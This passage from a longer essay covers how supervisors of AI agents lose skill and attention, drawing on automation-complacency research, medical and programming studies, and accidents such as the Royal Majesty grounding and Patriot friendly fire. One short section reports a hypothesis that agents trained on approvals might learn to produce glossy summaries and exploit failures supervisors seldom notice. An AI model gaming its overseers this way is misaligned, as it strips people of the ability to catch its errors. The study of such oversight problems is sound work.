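3. Taking over requires skill in handling the process and the ability to work out what has gone wrong.
4. People keep these abilities by using them.
5. Automation takes away the routine work in which operators used to practise.

As automation improves, operators therefore become less prepared for the moments when they are needed, even though those moments may matter more than before. Bainbridge directed part of this argument at designers who want to remove operators because they consider them unreliable. In a passage quoted by the aviation site Inner Airmanship (2018), she pointed out that these designers make errors too, and that they leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support.

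Her example of a fading skill is moving a process's output to a new level. An experienced operator makes a few small adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. An expert who has spent years only watching may control the process like a beginner.

The same thing could happen in an office. Suppose a bookkeeper handles 50 invoices a week, two of them odd, and an agent takes over the 48 ordinary ones. She still gets practice with the odd invoices, but she learned to recognise them by handling thousands of ordinary ones. A new colleague who sees only odd invoices has nothing to compare them with. If a better agent leaves the bookkeeper one invoice a month, she will lose most of her remaining practice.

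Evidence from aviation supports part of the fourth premise. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, who found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Supervisors of agents need those mental skills far more than manual ones.

The second premise fits AI agents less well, because they also make mistakes in easy cases. The email agent that misread "4/6" was doing routine work. A supervisor of agents therefore needs expertise to notice errors in work that looks ordinary, as well as to handle emergencies.

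This loss need not happen, since an employer can pay people to keep practising. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model, explains why an employer might not. If the AI is faster or more accurate than a worker, involving the worker lowers output today, while the benefit comes later and only if the AI fails. As AI improves, relying on it costs the firm less, and maintaining the skill it displaces costs more. The model does not measure how strongly real firms respond to this incentive.

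### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of people losing a skill through using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors judge each other partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

In late 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4%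 of 648. Even with the tool on, the rate in the later period was only 25.3%.

The number of examinations, with and without AI, also nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this workload might explain the fall. The rate fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, which would happen if those centres had had an unusually good few months beforehand. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the study had no comparison group of centres without the tool.

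Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades, especially as the doctors still did almost half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a change in attention, which should recover sooner than lost knowledge.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any change lasted. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

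| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they used AI. Neither group ended up significantly better or worse than it began. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish result may be a temporary effect that occurs while doctors are still using AI for some of their patients.

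This trial could have missed a real loss, though. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had been working for well over a year by the last phase, and ordinary learning could have hidden some damage. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found no decline in unaided detection after doctors began using AI, but it has the same weakness. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in the Polish study.

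### Skills that never form

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill that someone once had. Such a loss is fairly easy to detect by comparison with the person's earlier performance, and in principle they can regain the skill by practising. If someone never learned the skill, there is no earlier performance to compare with, so they and their employer may not notice that it is missing.

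Experiments on learning to program provide better evidence about this problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers, more than half with at least seven years' coding experience, to learn Trio, a Python library (ready-made code that programmers build on) that was new to them. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution, and half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

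The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, not a significant difference. They averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, which a supervisor must do when an agent's code is wrong. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them by themselves, which probably taught them how to do it.

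Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
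| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are very small, and people chose how they worked, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

People who use AI for a task can understand less of what they did, and the gap can last at least two days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026), 55 computer science students worked on three programming problems with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on their code and the others 69%. On questions about what they had just done, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the others 53%, and 48 hours later the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT group had taken in less to begin with.

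Other trials have had conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. It also describes trials with 1,222 people in total, in which AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both cases, people did worse if they had used the AI to produce answers than if they had used it for explanations or hints.

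*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial that tested whether this difference in use matters by assigning it at random among 95 undergraduates reviewing construction engineering. Students who used AI with a structured way of asking questions scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than students who had only lecture slides. Those who used AI without this guidance did hardly any better than the slides group. AI can evidently teach people well, but delegating to an agent resembles the unguided use, because the point is to receive finished work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their study did, since its users at least had to think about what to ask.

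People also need jobs in which to learn. Junior recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) feared that they could not do parts of their work without AI, but they at least had jobs. NDTV reports that entry-level technical hiring is slowing at Anthropic. According to Axios, the company's chief executive has warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Bainbridge foresaw a version of this problem in automated plants, which rely on the skills of their first supervisors, who are former manual operators. The next generation will have had no chance to acquire those skills.

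### What Anthropic's engineers said

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some described a problem that Anthropic's report calls the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervision, which requires the coding skills that may fade when Claude does the coding. One engineer worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to work alone.

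The interviews suggest how this knowledge might be lost. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code but learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer misses this learning. A senior engineer felt fairly safe because they used AI mainly where they already knew what the answer should look like, but said a beginner would need deliberate effort to develop the same judgement. Some people had also stopped taking questions to their colleagues. One said 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. Another regretted that junior staff came to them less often, but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster.

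Several engineers were not worried. One said their skills were certainly fading but would come back if needed. Another said people who talk of "getting rusty" assume coding will one day return to how it was before AI, and doubted that it would. Others compared the change to earlier programming languages that automated low-level work such as managing a computer's memory. Most programmers forgot how to do that work and got on well without it.

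The comparison is imperfect. Programmers can forget about memory because the software that manages it follows fixed rules and rarely needs checking. But Claude makes its own choices, and the skill of judging them stays in use as long as someone has to do it.

These interviews are evidence of what engineers notice and fear, but they do not measure loss of skill. Engineers with strong opinions were probably more likely to volunteer, and their answers were not anonymous. The models they used are now old, and they have delegated much more since.

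### Whether overseeing weakens the overseer

Bainbridge blamed the loss of knowledge on the loss of practice. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Most requests from an agent are routine, so people learn to judge them quickly and by habit, and do not easily switch to careful thought when an unusual one arrives. They also have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who became so distant from the code they were reviewing that even simple problems were hard to fix.

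Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that a model has done well. A tired supervisor tends to approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, so training on those approvals could produce more of them. Such summaries make it harder to spot a bad plan. An agent might also learn which failures supervisors seldom notice. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not measure how often it occurs.

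Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are real but modest, and that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* partly supports this view, finding that pooled studies of earlier technologies mostly point away from lasting harm. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They cite growing reports from users of failing attention, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with AI had weaker brain connectivity. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt, and that better reasoning has made some errors more common, such as inventing tools that do not exist.

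The contrast with search engines is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise, but difficult work often strengthens the person doing it. Lower brain activity would not by itself mean that writers had lost an ability, since one would expect it while an AI is helping them write. The claim about the speed of change is a forecast, and an agent that improves faster might also need less correction.

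Of the studies of skill, the Norwegian trial supports the objection most directly, because it tested the same people before and after they used AI. But those doctors still did every examination themselves while the tool pointed things out. Someone who hands whole tasks to agents stops practising, so the trial offers only limited reassurance. The programming experiments are closer to agent work, and they give good grounds to think that people learn less about unfamiliar work when AI does it for them. However, they lasted only an hour or two and tested new skills, so they don't show whether an experienced supervisor gets worse. None of these studies tested experienced people before and after months of supervising agents, so the claim that supervising agents erodes a supervisor's skills remains a reasonable hypothesis.

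## Why people stop checking reliable machines

Supervisors also miss errors they know how to catch, because they don't look or don't take in what they see. Psychologists began to measure this in the early 1990s, mostly by giving people a simulated cockpit with an automatic helper that occasionally failed. Their experiments show fairly clearly that people check a machine less when it behaves predictably and they have other things to do. It is harder to say whether people are wrong to do this, because checking takes time and most checks of a reliable machine find nothing.

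### A steady helper

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a PC simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the main version, participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants were supposed to notice those. Its success rate stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

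After about 20 minutes, people using a steady automated routine detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine kept changing. Both groups had worked for the same length of time, so the ordinary decline in vigilance cannot explain the difference. In another version, people only had to watch the systems. They detected the failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine was steady.

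People with attention to spare used it to check, and people with three tasks took attention away from the one that seemed to run well on its own, so lack of effort is a poor explanation. Because the experiment compared steady with changing performance, it also suggests that predictability makes people less watchful, beyond the effect of a high success rate. A manager with four agents is in a similar position to the people with three tasks, especially if one agent has produced similar results every week for months.

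### Missing alarms and wrong instructions

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published an experiment that measured both forms of automation bias, which are missing what the machine did not flag (errors of omission) and acting on its bad advice (errors of commission). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the same kind of experiment in detail.

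Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when the needle on any of four gauges entered a red zone. A needle returned to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't react. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

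There were 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of the 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

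The researchers counted an unannounced event as missed only if the student did nothing at all, so students apparently did not notice the 41% of events they missed. The errors of commission are more surprising, because a correct reading was on the same screen as the wrong instruction. Only one student rejected all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed every one.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. A person can therefore give a cautious opinion of a machine when asked and still rely on it while working. Surveys that ask people how much they trust their AI tools may be a poor measure of how carefully they check them.

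The aid still improved the students' overall score. With it, they responded correctly to about 11 more of the ordinary events and about six fewer of the 12 events where it failed. But that score counts all mistakes equally. If a mistake on one of the 12 did more than 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid. In real work, the cases a machine gets wrong may well be the more harmful ones, and an average score would not show that.

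The students took part for course credit and faced no consequences for missing a gauge. Professionals have more reason to be careful, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found automation bias in experts as well as beginners.

### Rare errors and wrong advice

A person who does check still has to spot the error, which becomes harder as errors become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. This matters for airport baggage screening, where almost every bag is harmless.

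Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to recognise a fault from their readiness to report one, which shows how this can happen without any loss of ability. Suppose a supervisor has a sensitivity (d′) of 2.1, as in the earlier example of someone reading an agent's messages, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, whether missed faults or false alarms. The supervisor does best by reporting a fault only when the evidence for it outweighs the odds against it. If one item in a hundred is faulty, those odds are 99 to 1.

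| Share of items that are faulty | Faults missed | Sound items wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 87% | 0.06% |

This ideal supervisor is equally good at recognising faults in every row. The policy makes sense if all mistakes are equally harmful, but it is a bad one if a missed fault does much more harm than a false alarm. If a missed fault does 100 times as much harm and one item in a hundred is faulty, the supervisor should report faults about as readily as in the first row. In 1,000 items, that would catch eight or nine of the ten faults and raise nearly 150 false alarms. Someone who has to investigate each alarm may soon start to require stronger evidence before reporting a fault.

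Wrong advice can also lead skilled people to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. The wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, and the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow them. Seeing the suggestion first may contribute. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, which found that people agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own.

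Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more susceptible to errors of omission. One possible reason is that expertise helps people judge a suggestion in front of them but does little when nothing prompts them to look. An experienced accountant might reject an agent's odd proposal at once and still never open the log that records a missing invoice.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that higher degrees of automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but made performance worse when it failed, partly because people had lost track of the situation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning disputed that the effect applies to complex real work, and reported data from a process-control simulation that they said contradicted it. Defenders of the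 effect replied that the simulation and its measures were too limited to support so strong a conclusion. The effect is therefore better established for laboratory tasks than for control rooms, and neither side studied AI agents.

### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's review offered a single explanation for these results. People with several tasks have to keep choosing where to look next, usually without thinking about it, and they look less often at a source that never surprises them. If that source is an automated task, they stop gathering the information that would reveal a failure, which researchers measure as complacency.

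Automation bias can develop in a similar way. Once a machine has given an answer, the person may not look for other evidence, or may look at it without much thought. The student who followed the aid and pressed the wrong button may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked without registering the reading. Either way, the person understands the situation less well.

A manager who skips a check on a reliable machine usually suffers no harm, because the machine's work was usually right. Each time this happens, skipping the next check seems more reasonable. A failure makes the manager more careful, but only for a while.

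The strongest support for this account is the 1993 finding that the problem disappeared when people had only one task. The account also fits evidence that more knowledge and practice are not enough, since people who know a machine makes mistakes can still be looking elsewhere when it makes one. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

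Skitka's results fit this account less well. If the aid freed attention for other work, the students who had it should have steered better, but their steering was not significantly different from the other students'. They also found the tasks just as difficult and reported just as much effort. Perhaps the aid's messages took up the attention that it saved. These students checked less without any measurable gain in their main task, so a sensible shift of attention is at most part of the explanation.

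### When checking pays

In most jobs a person who checks one thing has less time for another. Checking a piece of work is worthwhile, on average, if

error rate × chance of finding the error × loss > cost of checking.

The left side is the loss the check is expected to prevent. Suppose the manager's spreadsheet agent enters invoices. Checking an entry against the invoice takes three minutes, and the manager's time is worth 60 euros an hour, so each check costs three euros. A check finds 80% of errors, and an undetected error costs 500 euros on average. These figures are invented.

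| | Error rate of 1% | Error rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that one check prevents, on average | €4.00 | €0.40 |
| Cost of one check | €3.00 | €3.00 |
| Loss prevented by checking 1,000 entries | €4,000 | €400 |
| Cost of checking 1,000 entries | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Loss per error above which checking pays | €375 | €3,750 |

At an error rate of 1%, the manager should check every entry. At 0.1%, checking everything would cost 3,000 euros and save only 400, so the manager should not check ordinary entries. One entry in a thousand will then be wrong, and the manager may look careless when someone finds it, even though skipping the check was the right decision. An invoice for which an error would cost 5,000 euros is still worth checking, since the expected saving of four euros is more than the check costs.

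The chance of finding an error can also change. If errors become so rare that the manager spots only 40% of them, a check at an error rate of 0.1% prevents an average loss of 20 cents. The manager may also be worse at the task than the agent. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, recall Bainbridge's point that companies install automation because it does a job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working properly.

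People often respond to the cost by checking less thoroughly. A 15-second glance at an entry costs 25 cents. If it finds 5% of errors, it saves an average of 25 cents per entry at the 1% error rate and 2.5 cents at the 0.1% rate. The glance breaks even with the less reliable agent and costs more than it saves with the more reliable one, although the manager may feel that every entry has been reviewed. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers who oversee coding agents take similar shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

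The hardest part is finding out the error rate. Suppose the manager has checked 100 entries and found no errors. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% would produce this result 90% of the time, but an agent with an error rate of 1% would also do so 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the manager must check about 300 entries without finding an error, which takes 15 hours. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 entries and 150 hours, or roughly four working weeks. Few people will do this before deciding that an agent is reliable enough to leave alone.

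### Sensible choices that fail together

Suppose the agent's error rate is 0.1%, and the manager correctly stops checking. A few months later a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, and the rate rises to 2%. Each check would now prevent a loss of eight euros on average, and the expected loss on every 1,000 unchecked entries has risen from 500 euros to 10,000. The manager should start checking again but has no reason to think so, because only a check would reveal the errors, and without one the manager sees none, just as before the change.

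A check can prevent a loss, but it also provides information about the agent, which the rule for a single check leaves out. If the manager still checked one entry in ten, the 100 checks in every 1,000 entries would cost 300 euros and have an 80% chance of finding at least one error at the new rate, compared with 8% at the old one. At the old rate, none of those checks would have been worth its cost just for catching an error in that entry. Richard and colleagues make the related point that operators of military systems can calibrate their reliance only against a defined baseline of performance. A manager who checks nothing has no up-to-date baseline.

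The person who decides whether to check may also not be the one who pays for the mistake. If a wrong entry costs the client 450 euros and the manager 50, a three-euro check at the 1% error rate saves the manager an average of 40 cents, but saves the manager and client together an average of four euros. A manager who considers only their own costs will skip this check even though it is worth doing, and the client may not know that nobody is checking.

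Adding a second reviewer can weaken each reviewer's reason to check. If a colleague in accounts also catches 80% of errors, the manager's check matters only for the 20% the colleague misses, and its value at a 1% error rate falls from four euros to 80 cents. The colleague can make the same calculation about the manager. If both skip the check because they expect the other to do it, all ten errors in 1,000 entries get through.

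Averages can also mislead people about the loss. An average of 500 euros per error might come from 99 errors that cost almost nothing and one that costs nearly 50,000. Someone who has seen 20 errors then has an 82% chance of never having seen the expensive kind. People who haven't seen it will believe that the agent's mistakes don't matter much.

The same problem can affect many organisations at once. Thousands of companies may use agents built on the same model, and each may have good reason to stop checking their work. If an update makes the model worse at reading dates, all of those agents start making the same mistake in the same week. A company deciding whether to check its own invoices would have no reason to consider this shared risk.

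### The dispute over complacency

If skipping a check can be the right decision, a missed failure does not prove that anyone was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers can judge complacency only by comparing how often a person checks a system with how often they would check it under the best strategy. Even someone who follows the best strategy will miss failures that happen while they are attending to something else.

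*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares people's monitoring with the best strategy in a flight simulation where a computer handles one of the tasks. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and its best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. People using constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, in line with the earlier findings. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse. The result depends on the penalties the model assigns, but it shows that poor detection is different from growing carelessness.

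Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made a broader criticism, using complacency as their main example. They called it a folk model, meaning an everyday idea that has passed into science without the usual tests. They argued that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts researchers can measure, that no evidence could refute it, and that people extend it to situations it was never meant to describe. They wanted researchers to pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to how people perform.

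Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, makes a similar objection to Parasuraman and Manzey's account, using a circular explanation that John Flach had warned about some 15 years before that account appeared. The investigator says the operator lost situation awareness because of complacency, then cites the loss of situation awareness as evidence that the operator was complacent.

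The objection is sound when the only evidence of complacency is the failure it is supposed to explain, as it often is after an accident. It is weaker against the experiments. In 1993 the researchers chose who would have steady automation and who would have several tasks, then counted the failures that people detected. If people with a single task had done just as badly, the explanation based on competing demands would have been in doubt, so the idea can fail a test, at least in that form. But the experiment shows how working conditions affect detection, and someone could accept every result without using the word "complacency".

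Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in 2008, arguing that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physical signs and people's own reports, can distinguish them from performance, and can prove claims about them wrong. They also objected that critics, including Dekker and David Woods in a 2002 paper, had caricatured their framework for designing automated systems as "abracadabra". That framework includes the four-part division of tasks described earlier. The reply defends the three concepts well, but complacency, which Dekker and Hollnagel had used as their main example, is not one of them.

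The two sides still disagree. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, say that the 2008 reply "thoroughly debunked" the critique. They were answering an article by de Winter and Eisma that described their field as fading and cited both the 2004 paper and a separate analysis that had found only weak links between measures of situation awareness and performance. Endsley and Sasangohar point to a review of 243 studies by Endsley, who also defined situation awareness. Among the studies that used objective measures, 89% found that situation awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. That correlation means situation awareness accounts for about a fifth of the variation in performance, which is useful but doesn't settle whether complacency explains anything.

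Hollnagel and Dekker have widened their criticism to the whole field, which they say has treated people as unreliable machine parts since the 1950s. They argue that variation in how people work keeps systems running, because no design or procedure can cover every situation. In one of their examples, from heart surgery, new monitoring equipment did not show blood pressure in a way the anaesthetic team could use. Before each operation, staff went through a long series of steps to rearrange the display, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen.

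On this view, a supervisor who checks a dependable agent less and a doubtful one more is adapting to the work in the same way. This view is a useful corrective, but adaptation can also go wrong. Skitka's students knew the gauges in front of them were accurate, yet they followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions.

The choice of word has consequences outside the laboratory. Dekker writes that 85% of the 1996 reports by Australia's transport safety investigators mentioned a "loss of situation awareness", and describes a prosecutor who used the phrase to argue that an operator had been criminally negligent. An investigator who knows the outcome can always find something that the operator should have looked at. A manager whose AI agent makes an expensive mistake could easily be blamed in the same way.

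A manager who skips the Friday review of an agent's spreadsheet is complacent only if the review was worth doing, given what the manager could have known about the agent's error rate and the harm an error might cause. If the manager had 60 approvals to get through that afternoon, it may be more useful to ask why the job left no time for the review.

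## Accidents and failures traced to over-reliance

Accident investigators have to work out whether an operator should have checked, and whether the job made checking difficult. They also look at things that laboratory experiments leave out, such as wiring, training and company rules. Office work has no equivalent investigators, so what we know of its failures comes from court decisions and the people affected.

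### The Royal Majesty, 1995

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered it along a programmed route, using GPS positions to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the GPS receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading without allowing for wind or current. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot was not programmed to check for that mark.

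An east-northeasterly wind then pushed the ship sideways at about half a mile an hour. The next evening it ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The investigation was led by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that examines transport accidents. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes five checks that could have revealed the error:

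| Check | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| The GPS receiver's own warning | It chirped for one second and showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters, in a room behind the main console. Nobody had connected the external alarm |
| Plotting the position on a chart every hour | The officers took the positions from the same GPS receiver |
| The autopilot's position alarm | It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate, but both now came from the same speed and compass data, so they agreed |
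| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation receiver | It was working, but the officers treated it as a backup |
| The depth alarm | Someone had left it at zero, the harbour setting, instead of three metres. It might have given 40 minutes' warning |

The chief officer testified that he compared GPS with Loran-C at 5 and 6 pm on the second day and found their positions about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted steadily, the gap would have been about 14 miles by then. The Board concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

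At about 6:45 pm the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from seeing it by eye, and it was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. He told the ship's master that they had passed the entrance buoy. The second officer, who had trained on the ship for three weeks before standing watch alone, took over at 8 pm. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, which were on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action. He never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The master came to the bridge twice during that watch, but the plotted chart and radar map he looked at both used the GPS position.

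The Board described the officers as "sailing the map display". It named four probable causes: their over-reliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them, faults in the design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. GPS had worked well on the ship for three and a half years, which may have convinced the officers that they no longer needed two independent sources.

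Two months after the accident, the Board urged shipping organisations to warn operators of similar ships, and the organisations did. The autopilot's manufacturer changed its software and stopped pairing the system with receivers that could switch to dead reckoning. The Board also asked for automatic comparison of independent receivers and for alarms that continue until someone turns them off.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

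Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies the aircraft and missiles its radar detects. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

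According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They also lacked the codes for another kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew had followed the rules, and their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that "no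 single cause was to blame".

After this, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* how the precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, and the tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only that they should prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F-18.

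The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and hit at least eight. But Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks, and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. If the computer had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the threats on the screen would have been friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18% of Patriot's actual engagements were against friendly aircraft.

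The operators were also out of practice at telling aircraft apart. They had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The Air Force responded by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence, and similar limits were still in force when Hawley wrote. The British introduced an IFF check with ground controllers after every take-off and modified the Tornado's cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board called for operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. Hawley reports that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong and teaches trainees to question its classifications. But training was not much longer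 than before, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests that departed from the script.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars was travelling at 45 mph towards Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

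The car was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 metres a second, and was more than 100 metres from Herzberg when the software detected her. A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down towards a phone near the bottom of the centre console. The operator looked up about a second before the impact, when the car was about 20 metres from Herzberg, and began to steer two hundredths of a second before it.

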